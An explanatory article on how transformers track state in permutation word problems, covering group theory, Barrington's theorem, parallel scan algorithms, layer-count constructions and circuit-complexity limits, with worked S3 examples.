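# How transformers track state by combining partial results across layers

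## State tracking, permutations and the parts of a transformer

State tracking is the task of working out what state something is in after a series of changes. In the shell game, a ball lies under one of three identical cups, someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the player must say where the ball ends up. Following a chess game also requires state tracking, since each move changes the board. So does following a computer program, which overwrites its variables, or a story, in which people and objects move about. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give an informal definition that covers all of these cases, in which a text gives a sequence of updates to the world and the solver must determine the resulting state.

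Language models constantly have to solve such problems. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers, and it is not obvious how these layers can track a list of changes of any length. Researchers have mostly studied this question using a simplified shell game, in which the model reads a list of rearrangements and reports the final order of the objects.

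The shell game requires tracking only if the cups look alike. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) points out that if each cup looked different, a player could ignore the swaps and search the last frame for the right cup. With identical cups, the player has to follow the swaps in order. Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. The same two swaps in the opposite order give ACB and then CAB.

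### Permutations, groups and parity

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) writes a permutation as a string of digits, in which the first digit gives the new place of the object currently in first place, the second digit gives the new place of the object currently in second place, and so on. For example, 42315 exchanges the first and fourth objects, which turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which turns DBCAE into DBAEC.

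Doing one permutation after another is called composition, and the result is always another permutation. Here the result is 32514, which takes ABCDE to DBAEC in one step. Mathematicians often write the later permutation on the left, but Li and colleagues write from left to right, in the order a model reads its input, so 42315 · 12534 = 32514.

An input that changes the state is an update, $a_t$, and the state after it is the product of all updates so far:

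$$s_t = a_0 a_1 \cdots a_t$$

Updates and states are therefore the same kind of object. The product of any run of consecutive updates is also an object of this kind, even if the run starts partway through the sequence. For example, the segment product $a_3a_4a_5$ describes the combined effect of those three updates on any arrangement.

Composition is also associative: the order of the permutations matters, but the placing of the brackets does not. Take the two permutations above and add a third, 21345, which exchanges the first two objects. Multiplying from the left gives

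(42315 · 12534) · 21345 = 32514 · 21345 = 31524.

Multiplying the last two first gives

42315 · (12534 · 21345) = 42315 · 21534 = 31524.

The second calculation reached the right answer without ever computing the state after two updates. It used the segment product 21534 instead.

A group is a set with an associative way of combining any two members into a third. It has an identity that changes nothing (12345 here), and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of *n* objects form a group, Sn. S3 has 6 members, S4 has 24 and S5 has 120.

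Any permutation breaks down into swaps of two objects. There are many ways to do this, but for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and this property is its parity. 42315 is a single swap and so is odd; 12534 takes two swaps and is even; their product is odd. In general, writing $\epsilon$ for parity, with 0 for even and 1 for odd,

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \epsilon(a_0) + \epsilon(a_1) + \cdots + \epsilon(a_t) \mod 2.$$

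Parity is much easier to compute than the state because the sum is the same in any order, so counting the odd updates is enough. Liu and Lee note that parity fully determines the state when there are two cups. With five objects, it only cuts the 120 candidates to 60. The 60 even permutations of five objects form their own group, A5, because combining two even permutations always gives an even one.

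### The word problem

Algebraists call a sequence of group elements a word, and computing its product is the word problem for that group. In most of the experiments on transformers, the model reads $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and must output $s_t$ at every position $t$.

Much of the appeal of permutation tasks is practical. A few lines of code give the true state at every position, whereas two readers of a story may disagree about who knows what. Partial knowledge also helps a solver very little. Because every element has an inverse, changing any single update changes the final state. If the updates are independent and uniformly random over S5, a solver that misses one of them is left with 120 equally likely answers. Groups of the same size can also differ in structure, which allows clean comparisons. Merrill and colleagues compared A5 with two easier groups that also have 60 elements, so the number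 of possible answers could not explain a difference in difficulty.

The theoretical reason comes from a doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986), which showed how to rewrite any Boolean formula as a sequence of permutations of five objects. A Boolean formula is an expression that joins true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and NOT. The product of the sequence is the identity if the formula is false and a five-cycle if it is true. A five-cycle is a permutation that, applied repeatedly, moves each object through all five places before returning it to its own.

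A single input *x* becomes a single permutation: 23451 if *x* is true, and 12345 if it is false. The clever part is AND. For "*x* and *y*" the sequence has four permutations, of which *x* controls the first and third and *y* the second and fourth. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Boolean Formulas, NC1, and M-Programs*, write out the four cases, which look like this in digit notation:

| *x* | *y* | Sequence | Product |
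|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 12345 · 12345 · 12345 · 12345 | 12345 |
| false | true | 12345 · 31524 · 12345 · 24153 | 12345 |
| true | false | 23451 · 12345 · 51234 · 12345 | 12345 |
| true | true | 23451 · 31524 · 51234 · 24153 | 35214 |

The third permutation undoes the first, and the fourth undoes the second. When either input is false, its two permutations have no effect and the other two cancel. When both are true, the pairs don't cancel, because they are interleaved and order matters. The result, 35214, is again a five-cycle, so it can represent "true" in the next AND. Relabelling the objects turns any five-cycle into any other without lengthening the sequence. NOT adds no length either, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of nesting multiplies the length by at most four, so a formula with *d* levels becomes a sequence of at most $4^d$ permutations.

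Three objects are too few for this. In S3 the leftover is always the identity or one of the two rotations. The leftover from any two of these is the identity, so nothing else remains at the second level. The same happens in S4, only later. A group is called solvable if its leftovers eventually all become the identity. S5 and A5 are not solvable. Whether a group is solvable makes a large difference to how many layers a transformer needs.

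Finite automata reduce to permutations too. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of internal states that changes state with each symbol it reads. *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (Barrington, 2019) explains that each symbol acts as a function on those states, so running the machine amounts to composing functions. A Boolean formula with fairly few levels can compose them, and that formula can be converted into a sequence of permutations. In this sense, a solver for S5 can handle a great many tracking tasks.

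The translation lengthens the input, sometimes considerably. It relates the problems to one another, but it doesn't show that a trained network solves them with related mechanisms. Li and colleagues leave open whether models that track permutations in a certain way use the same method on situations described in ordinary language. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) adds that the A5 task leaves out some of what state tracking involves in discourse or code. A permutation task has a fixed set of slots and one correct readout, whereas a reader who gathers that Mary has ended up with a book uses that fact more loosely, to expect some mention of reading.

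### The transformer as a grid

A transformer splits its input into tokens and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. In the word problem, each permutation is usually one token. Each layer in turn revises these vectors. The vectors form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers stacked from bottom to top. The vector at position *t* after layer *l* is $h_{t,l}$. In the bottom row, $h_{t,0}$ encodes the update $a_t$ and nothing about its neighbours.

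Every transformer layer has two steps, which *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes as mixing across positions and then computing within each position.

Attention combines information from different positions. For each position, the layer computes weights over the positions available to it and returns to that position a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The weights depend on the content of the vectors. They may fall almost entirely on one earlier position, which in effect fetches one item, or spread over many, which does something like counting. In a causal transformer, the kind that generates text, no weight falls on later positions.

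The feed-forward step is a small network that acts on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere, so it can't move information between positions. But once attention has brought two permutations to the same position, the feed-forward step can compute their product.

Both steps add their output to the existing vector at a position, and this running total is called the residual stream. An update that enters at the first layer can therefore still be present many layers later, alongside whatever the layers have computed since.

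Together these parts determine where information can travel. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) states that a vector at layer *l* can influence layer *l* + 1 only at its own position and at later ones. Information can return from a deep layer to a shallow one only when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes the next input. This channel carries only about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, and a model that must answer in a single pass over the input does not have it.

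### Probes and patches

Nobody can read a state off a residual stream by eye, so researchers rely on two main tools.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts some quantity, such as the state $s_t$ or its parity, from the vector $h_{t,l}$. The researcher trains the probe on vectors from one set of sequences and tests it on another, leaving the transformer unchanged. For S5, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.8%, so a probe that scores 10% at layer 3 and 95% at layer 6 is strong evidence that the state becomes readable between those layers. A high score is not evidence that the model uses what the probe found. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that no linear classifier can detect.

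Activation patching tests for use. The researcher takes a clean sequence and makes a corrupted copy, for instance by replacing $a_0$ with a different permutation, which is certain to change the final state. The model then runs on the corrupted sequence while the researcher overwrites chosen vectors with the ones from the clean run. If the output swings back to the clean answer, those vectors carried information that the prediction depended on. Li and colleagues score the swing as

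$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *D* is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted one. A score near 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score near 1 that it restored the clean answer. Their main experiments use prefix patching, which restores every position up to a chosen one at a chosen layer. Repeating this across the grid shows how far along the sequence the relevant information has moved by each layer.

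### Many updates, few layers

The obvious way to track a state is to update it with each new input, but in a transformer each update moves the state at least one layer higher. Suppose that $s_{t-1}$ first appears at position *t* − 1 after layer *l*. If the model builds $s_t$ by combining $s_{t-1}$ with $a_t$, the result can appear after layer *l* + 1 at the earliest. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that the state eventually reaches the top of the model, leaving no layers for further updates.

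Yet small transformers can handle more than one update per layer. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer models on S5 sequences of up to 16 updates, each drawn from a set of 12 permutations. With enough training, the models were reliable up to six updates but fell to chance by twelve. Two layers that each applied one update could handle only two, so at least one layer must have processed several. Associativity allows this, because a model can compute $a_2a_3$ before it has computed $a_0a_1$. With *T* updates and only *L* layers, does a trained model apply the updates one by one until it runs out of layers, or does it combine them in some other order?

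## Composing updates in a logarithmic number of layers

Suppose each position starts with its own update and, in each layer, multiplies in one value from further left. In the first layer, position 7 fetches $a_6$ from position 6 and forms $a_6a_7$. Position 5 forms $a_4a_5$ in the same layer, so position 7 can fetch that product in the second layer and form $a_4a_5a_6a_7$. In the third layer, it fetches $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ from position 3, which completes the state. Three layers therefore combine eight updates, and a fourth would combine sixteen.

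Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. If $h_{t,l}$ stands for the permutation that the vector at position *t* encodes after layer *l*, and $h_{t,0} = a_t$, the rule is

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1} \cdot h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

After *l* merges, position *t* holds $a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$, the product of the last $2^l$ updates. The fetch distance doubles with each merge (1, 2, 4, and so on) because the segments have to be adjacent. After *l* − 1 merges, the segment at position *t* is $2^{l-1}$ updates long, so the segment that ends just before it is stored $2^{l-1}$ positions to the left. A shorter fetch would apply some updates twice, and a longer one would skip some.

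The method is much older than transformers. Hillis and Steele (1986) described it in *Data Parallel Algorithms* for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors that all carried out the same instruction at once. Each processor held one item, much as each position in a transformer holds one token. Computer scientists call the computation a scan, or prefix sum, because it returns the running total at every item. Hillis and Steele put the earlier item on the left of each product so that the method would also work for operations in which order matters.

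### Eight updates, merged and applied in turn

Here is the algorithm applied to eight permutations of three objects. A transformer can solve S3 with a fixed number of layers, but we use it here because its products are short enough to check by hand. Positions in bold have reached their final state $s_t$.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | **132** | 213 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |
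| Merge 1 | **132** | **231** | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 | 231 |
| Merge 2 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | 213 | 312 | 321 | 213 |
| Merge 3 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | **231** | **123** | **132** | **231** |

In the first merge, position 5 fetches 213 from position 4 and computes 213 · 312 = 132. In the second, it fetches 213 from position 3 and computes 213 · 132 = 312. In the third, it fetches 231 from position 1 and computes 231 · 312 = 123. This is the identity, so the first six updates happen to cancel out.

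The sequential algorithm gets the same answers more slowly because it updates only one position per layer. In layer *l*, position *l* takes the finished state of its left neighbour and applies its own update.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | **132** | 213 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |
| Layer 1 | **132** | **231** | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |
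| Layer 2 | **132** | **231** | **312** | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |
| Layer 3 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |
| Layer 4 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | **231** | 312 | 132 | 213 |
| Layer 5 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | **231** | **123** | 132 | 213 |
| Layer 6 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | **231** | **123** | **132** | 213 |
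| Layer 7 | **132** | **231** | **312** | **132** | **231** | **123** | **132** | **231** |

After three layers, the sequential algorithm has finished four positions and the associative algorithm has finished all eight. A hundred updates take 99 layers with the sequential algorithm and seven with the associative one.

### The start of the sequence

Positions near the start soon have nothing left to fetch. In the second merge, for instance, position 1 would have to fetch from position −1. The simplest remedy is to imagine identity updates before the sequence, since multiplying by 123 changes nothing. Hillis and Steele instead leave a processor idle when it has no partner, which gives the same result. After *l* merges, position *t* covers the updates from position max(0, *t* − 2^*l* + 1) through *t*. Position *t* therefore needs ⌈log₂(*t* + 1)⌉ merges, and a sequence of *T* updates needs ⌈log₂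 *T*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The pseudocode that Li and colleagues give lets a position merge only while *l* ≤ log(*t* + 1), but the logarithm needs to be rounded up. Position 2 has three updates to combine, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the code, read literally, stops after one merge. This leaves 321, the product of $a_1$ and $a_2$, instead of the state 312. Without rounding, only positions where the number of updates is a power of two (0, 1, 3, 7 and so on) get the correct state.

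Li and colleagues also set the value at any position before the start equal to the value at position 0. This is harmless because their condition prevents those values from being used. Padding with the identity is safer, though, because a model that kept merging would otherwise apply the first update twice. In the example, the second application would cancel the first, since 132 · 132 = 123.

### Maps from an unknown earlier state

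After two merges, position 7 holds 213, an instruction to swap the first two objects in whatever order update 3 left them. It can't hold a state yet because it has no information about the first four updates, and the objects are never in the order 213 during the example. In the third merge, position 7 fetches 132, which takes ABC to ACB. Applying 213 to ACB then gives CAB, the correct final order. Position 7 never computes the states after updates 4, 5 and 6.

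In a permutation task, states and instructions are written the same way, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. It is clearer in the shell game. With three cups, a player who follows the swaps one at a time only has to remember which of three places the ball is in. A player who comes in halfway through doesn't know where the ball started, so they have to remember where it would end up from each starting place, which is one of the six permutations in S3. With five cups, there are 5 possible places and 120 possible permutations. Merging updates therefore saves layers but requires each position to hold more information.

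The same holds for any finite automaton. One of Hillis and Steele's examples is the first stage of a compiler, which splits a program's text into words and symbols. A plus sign right after a quotation mark means addition if the mark closes a quotation, but is just a character if the mark opens one. Which case applies depends on the earlier text, so a processor in the middle stores a list giving the next state for each of the automaton's nine possible current states. To compose two lists, the processor looks up each entry of the earlier list in the later one. After the scan, every processor reads the entry for the actual starting state. Hillis and Steele acknowledge that this takes far more computation per character than running the automaton normally, and that it is worthwhile only for long texts.

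### Fewer steps or fewer multiplications

The scan in the example does more multiplications than necessary. A tree that multiplies neighbours in pairs finds the product of eight updates with seven multiplications, but it gives only the final product and leaves at least half the processors idle at every step. Hillis and Steele use the idle processors to compute the running product at every position in the same three steps, which takes 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 multiplications. For *n* items, where *n* is a power of two, their method takes $n \log_2 n - n + 1$ multiplications, compared with *n* − 1 for the sequential method.

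The other standard scan, named after the computer scientist Guy Blelloch, uses fewer operations. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara illustrate it with running sums of the numbers 1 to 8. Adding neighbours in pairs gives 3, 7, 11, 15, and the running sums of those four numbers are 3, 10, 21, 36. These are the correct totals for every second place. Each remaining total takes at most one more addition, such as 10 + 5 = 15 at the fifth place.

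*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scan as two passes over a tree. The upward pass multiplies neighbours in pairs and keeps every intermediate product. The downward pass gives each branch the product of all updates to its left. A left-hand branch receives the same value as its parent, and a right-hand branch receives that value multiplied by the stored product of the branch beside it. Each position ends up with the product of all updates before its own.

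| Method | Steps, 8 updates | Multiplications | Steps, 1,024 updates | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Hillis–Steele | 3 | 17 | 10 | 9,217 |
| Blelloch | 6 | 14 | 20 | 2,046 |

On a machine with fewer processors than items, Blelloch's scan is usually better because it uses fewer multiplications. A transformer has a limited number of layers, but each layer runs the same computation at every position whether or not the result is useful, so extra multiplications take no extra time. The associative algorithm of Li and colleagues therefore follows Hillis and Steele, whose scan needs fewer layers.

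### How one layer performs a merge

Liu and colleagues worked out exact weights for a merge, in which attention retrieves the earlier segment's product and the feed-forward step multiplies the two products. They proved (Theorem 1) that a transformer with ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ layers can compute the state of any finite automaton at each of *T* positions.

Each layer in their construction has two parallel attention heads. One head reads the position's own value, and the other reads the value $2^{l-1}$ places to the left. Both heads choose where to read using the positional encoding, a few numbers in each vector that mark the token's place in the sequence, regardless of which permutations are there. Liu and colleagues use two numbers, which place position *t* at angle π*t*/*T* on a circle. To look four places back, the head rotates the circle by four steps, so that each position lines up with the one four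 places before it.

Attention scores are highest where two points on the circle coincide. In a long sequence, neighbouring points almost coincide too, so the construction multiplies the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than *T*². Nearly all the attention weight then falls on the right position.

The feed-forward step now has to compose two permutations, each stored as a list of numbers, so 231 is (2, 3, 1). Liu and colleagues use one unit to detect each possible move in the earlier permutation, such as "the first object moves to third place". Three objects need nine of these detectors and five objects need 25. A lookup table of all possible pairs of permutations would need 14,400 entries for S5.

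In the last merge at position 7, the earlier permutation is 132 and the later one is 213. The detector for "first to first" fires and selects the first entry of the later permutation, which is 2. The detector for "second to third" selects the third entry, 3, and the detector for "third to second" selects the second entry, 1. The result is 231, as in the table.

With *n* objects, a unit does the selection by adding *n* times the detector's output (0 or 1) to the entry, subtracting *n*, and replacing any negative result with zero. This leaves the entry unchanged if the detector has fired and gives zero otherwise. Small errors do not build up from layer to layer, because attention retrieves every number to within 0.1 and the detectors still work with errors of up to 0.25.

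Liu and colleagues also pad the start of the sequence differently, filling the earlier positions with a map that sends every state to the starting state. For a ball that starts under the first cup, the padding is (1, 1, 1). Once a segment reaches back into the padding, its product sends every state to the state at the segment's last position. At position 7 of the example, the product would be (2, 2, 2), meaning the ball is under the second cup.

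A layer could also merge more than two segments at a time, but the number of possible combinations rises steeply. Liu and colleagues consider a model that applies √*T* updates in each of √*T* layers and note that, without exploiting the automaton's structure, its width would have to grow exponentially with √*T*. With 12 possible updates, there are 1,728 combinations to tell apart if a layer merges three at a time, and about 62 billion if it merges ten. Two layers that merge only pairs can handle at most four updates. The two-layer models of Tirosh and colleagues handled six, possibly by merging updates in threes in the first layer and joining the two triples in the second, though the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

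### One block of layers for any length

The weights in Liu and colleagues' construction depend on *T*, which sets the spacing of the positions on the circle and the factor that sharpens the attention, so a model built for eight updates has the wrong weights for sixteen. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) object that the theorem therefore supplies a different model for every length. They also object that it relies on an unusual positional encoding and leaves out the residual stream. They constructed a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights that are the same for every input length. For an input of length *n*, it runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times, then runs nine more layers.

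A repeated block uses the same weights on every pass, but the distance of its fetch has to double each time. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by marking each token as active or inactive. All tokens are active at first. On each pass, every active token multiplies its value by that of the nearest active token to its left, and then every second active token becomes inactive. With eight updates, numbered 0 to 7, positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 stay active after the first pass, positions 3 and 7 after the second, and position 7 after the third. Because the spacing between active tokens doubles on each pass, the block can use the same weights to fetch from the previous active token every time.

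Fetching and multiplying take at most four layers, including the work of removing old products. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so to replace an old product with a new one, it must also add the old one's negative. Otherwise, old products would corrupt the next pass.

The other job, deciding which tokens stay active, runs in parallel and takes all eight layers. Each token counts the active tokens up to and including itself, and stays active if the count is even. Counting is easy for attention, since a uniform average over earlier positions gives the fraction that are active. Checking whether the count is even is harder and takes seven layers. The model marks positions whose index is a multiple of two. Each remaining position finds the nearest marked position to its left and uses it to compute the remainder when its own index is divided by two. A token whose count is 6 can then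 look up position 6 and copy its remainder.

The answer appears only at a special token at the end of the input, which collects products from tokens as they drop out. With the first six updates of the example, position 5 has dropped out after two passes with $a_4a_5$ = 132, and the end token collects this product. Position 3 drops out on the next pass with $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ = 132. The end token multiplies that in on the left and gets 132 · 132 = 123, the correct state. When the length is an exact power of two, collecting the last product takes one more pass than ⌈log₂ *n*⌉. Eight of the nine final layers provide that pass, and the ninth checks whether the automaton has ended in an accepting state.

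If each layer may have its own weights, most of this bookkeeping is unnecessary. A layer's position in the sequence of merges can be built into its weights, so it can compute which tokens are active by itself, and one layer replaces eight. Merrill and Sabharwal's Corollary 1.1 gives a total of 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers.

| Updates | Sequential algorithm | Liu and colleagues | Merrill and Sabharwal, separate weights | Merrill and Sabharwal, repeated block |
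|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 33 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 33 | 65 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 45 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 20 | 85 | 169 |

The columns are not quite comparable, because Liu and colleagues' model gives the state at every position and Merrill and Sabharwal's gives it only at the end. Both proofs also choose the weights by hand, so they establish what a transformer can represent but not what it will learn in training. Still, the table separates the layers needed for merging from the rest. Doubling the length requires only one more merge, and any layers beyond one per doubling are used to find the right partner and keep the residual stream clean.

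The formula also gives the longest input that a model of a given depth is sure to handle. With 32 layers, 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 allows 64 updates, and with 80 layers it allows 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give figures of 107 and 440,000 in their introduction, which follow only if the logarithm is not rounded up. Their later formal bound for *d* layers, $2^{(d-9)/4} + 1$, is more conservative and gives about 55 for a 32-layer model.

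### Scans inside a single layer

The word "scan" also turns up in work on linear recurrent models such as Mamba and DeltaNet, where it means something different. These networks replace attention with a running state that each token updates by a rule of the form

$$s_t = E_t s_{t-1} + f_t,$$

where $E_t$ and $f_t$ depend on the token. Run from left to right, the rule needs as many steps as there are tokens, which makes training slow. But two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form. If one update halves the state and adds 1, and the next halves it and adds 3, together they turn *s* into 0.25*s* + 3.5. The combined rule is again a map from an unknown earlier state, and combining is associative, so a scan can compute every $s_t$ in a logarithmic number of steps. Yau and colleagues show that a long list of recent models, Mamba and DeltaNet among them, fit this template.

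These models run the whole scan inside one layer, so a network with 24 such layers runs 24 complete scans. A longer input adds steps to each scan but doesn't add layers. Programmers write the scan to evaluate a recurrence faster, and the result matches that of a left-to-right loop apart from rounding error. In a transformer that uses the associative algorithm, each merge takes at least one layer, and training has to produce the weights that perform it.

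Yau and colleagues also propose a class of networks between the two, which they call prefix-scannable models. These networks cut their input into chunks, encode each chunk, and combine the encodings in Blelloch's tree. A small trained network, which may use attention, combines each pair of encodings, and every merge uses the same weights, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer. This trained operation need not be associative, so the result can depend on how the encodings are grouped, and the model has to group them the same way when it generates text as it did in training.

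It does this by merging two finished blocks whenever they are the same size, much like carrying digits when adding binary numbers. After six chunks it stores one block of four and one block of two, as the end token in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction collected a product of two updates and a product of four. Its memory grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

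## When a fixed number of layers is enough and when depth must grow

Merging segments takes one more layer each time the sequence doubles in length, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use this method only up to a certain length. For some groups, a different method works at any length with a fixed number of layers. Two layers can track S3 over any number of updates, because the order of the updates matters only in a limited way. Nobody has found a fixed-depth method for S5 or A5, and finding one would disprove a widely held conjecture about Boolean circuits.

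### Two classes of circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each compute one true-or-false value from others. The number of gates is the circuit's size. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on the way from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can have any length *n* needs a family of circuits, one per length. Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the size and depth of these circuits must grow with *n*.

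NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log *n*. The word problem for S5 is in NC1 because a tree of pairwise products has about log₂ *n* levels, and a small circuit of fixed size can compute each product.

In TC0 the depth must stay the same at every input length, but a gate may read any number of values at once. Besides AND, OR and NOT, TC0 allows majority gates, which output "true" if more than half of their inputs are true. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least *k* of the other inputs are true, for any *k*. A circuit can therefore find the parity of *n* bits by counting the true ones. It runs this test for every *k* in parallel, picks out the *k* for which "at least *k*" holds and "at least *k* + 1" fails, and checks whether that *k* is odd. This takes four levels of gates for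 any *n*.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe NC1 is larger, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as open.

### Why a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0

An attention step multiplies, exponentiates, adds and divides numbers, and TC0 circuits can do all of this at every position in parallel. A feed-forward step does a limited amount of arithmetic at each position. Each layer becomes a fixed number of levels of gates, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. This result comes from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal, according to He and colleagues.

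It assumes that the width grows at most polynomially with *n* and that the model stores each number in about log *n* bits. Without a limit on precision, a single number could hold unlimited information. But with too few bits, attention can't count, because changing one item changes an average over *n* positions by only 1/*n*.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and a fixed number of bits stays within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits can't compute parity, so these models can't solve the S5 word problem, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The same argument also rules out S3, so it doesn't explain why S5 should be harder than S3. For that we need the version with log *n* bits.

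### The conditional argument for S5 and A5

Suppose that a fixed-depth transformer could solve the S5 word problem at every length. Take any problem in NC1. Its circuits have depth *c* log₂ *n* for some constant *c*, and they unroll into formulas with the same number of levels. Barrington's construction turns a formula with *d* levels into at most $4^d$ permutations, which here comes to

$$4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}.$$

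The sequence is therefore only polynomially longer than the input. Each permutation depends on a single input bit, so writing the sequence takes almost no computation. The transformer then multiplies the permutations, and the product shows whether the formula is true. Since the transformer is a TC0 circuit, the whole procedure is in TC0. The same steps work for every problem in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

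This is the reasoning behind Theorem 4 of Liu and colleagues, which covers every non-solvable automaton. The reasoning applies to A5 because Barrington's sequences consist of five-cycles and identities, which are all even permutations.

It also applies to tracking a single ball under five cups. Liu and colleagues give 60 as the smallest number of states for a non-solvable automaton, but five are enough. The identity leaves the ball in place and a five-cycle always moves it, so the ball's final position shows whether the formula is true.

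The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture. It implies that depth must grow with length if width grows only polynomially, but not that depth must grow as fast as log *T*. The argument would not apply to a model whose depth grew as slowly as log log *T*, because that model would fall outside TC0.

A model can use slightly fewer than log *T* layers. In Lemma 2, Liu and colleagues build a feed-forward step that looks up any function of its inputs, with one unit for each possible combination of inputs. Merging *m* segments of S5 at once this way takes about $120^m$ units. If *m* grows in proportion to log *T*, this number is still polynomial in *T*, and about log *T* / log log *T* layers are enough. The saving is of little practical use, because merging just three segments at a time takes 1.7 million units and, for a million updates, reduces the rounds of merging only from 20 to 13.

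The theorem also doesn't set a limit for any particular model at a given length. As He and colleagues note, a large enough circuit for one length can be a lookup table of all the answers.

### Tracking S3 in two layers

Let *a* be 231, which moves the first two objects one place to the right and the last one to the front, and let *b* be 132, which swaps the last two. Every permutation in S3 consists of zero, one or two *a*'s followed by at most one *b*:

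| | no *a* | *a* | *a*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| without *b* | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| with *b* | 132 | 321 | 213 |

The order of *a* and *b* matters, but only a little. The inverse of *a* is 312, and

$$ab = 231 \cdot 132 = 321 = 132 \cdot 312 = ba^{-1}.$$

Moving a *b* past an *a* therefore just turns the *a* into its inverse. In a long product, all the *b*'s can move to the right-hand end, and each *a* changes sign once for every *b* that came before it. If update *i* contains $k_i$ *a*'s and $e_i$ *b*'s, the state is $s_t = a^{K_t} b^{E_t}$, where

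$$E_t = e_0 + \cdots + e_t \mod 2,$$

$$K_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} (-1)^{e_0 + \cdots + e_{i-1}}\, k_i \mod 3.$$

The first sum is the parity of the state. The second is a signed count of 3-cycles, where each sign depends only on the parity of the earlier updates.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone walks around a circle of places and has two moves, "advance" and "reverse". With three places, this is S3. Each *a* is a step in the current direction, and each *b* is an about-turn. To find where the walker is, it's enough to work out which way they were facing at each step and then add up the steps.

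Here is the method applied to the eight updates from the previous section:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 132 | 213 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |
| Number of *a*'s | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Number of *b*'s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − |
| $K_t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
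| $E_t$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State | 132 | 231 | 312 | 132 | 231 | 123 | 132 | 231 |

At position 1, for instance, the update has two *a*'s. One *b* came before them, so they count as −2, which is 1 modulo 3. The two *b*'s cancel, so the state is a single *a*, or 231. All eight states match those from the associative algorithm.

A transformer can do this in two layers, the first for the parity and the second for the signed count. Liu and colleagues' Lemma 6 shows how one layer counts modulo *n*. At each position, attention puts weight 1/(2*T*) on every update so far and the remaining weight on a padding token, so the result is the running total divided by 2*T*. The feed-forward step then looks up the remainder, using four units for each possible total.

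There can be up to *nT* totals, so the lookup needs up to 4*nT* units. For a million updates, that is 8 million units for the parity and 12 million for the count modulo 3. The associative algorithm would need 20 layers for the same sequence, but its layers would be tiny. If the lookup's units had a periodic activation function, such as a sine, the number needed would not depend on the sequence's length.

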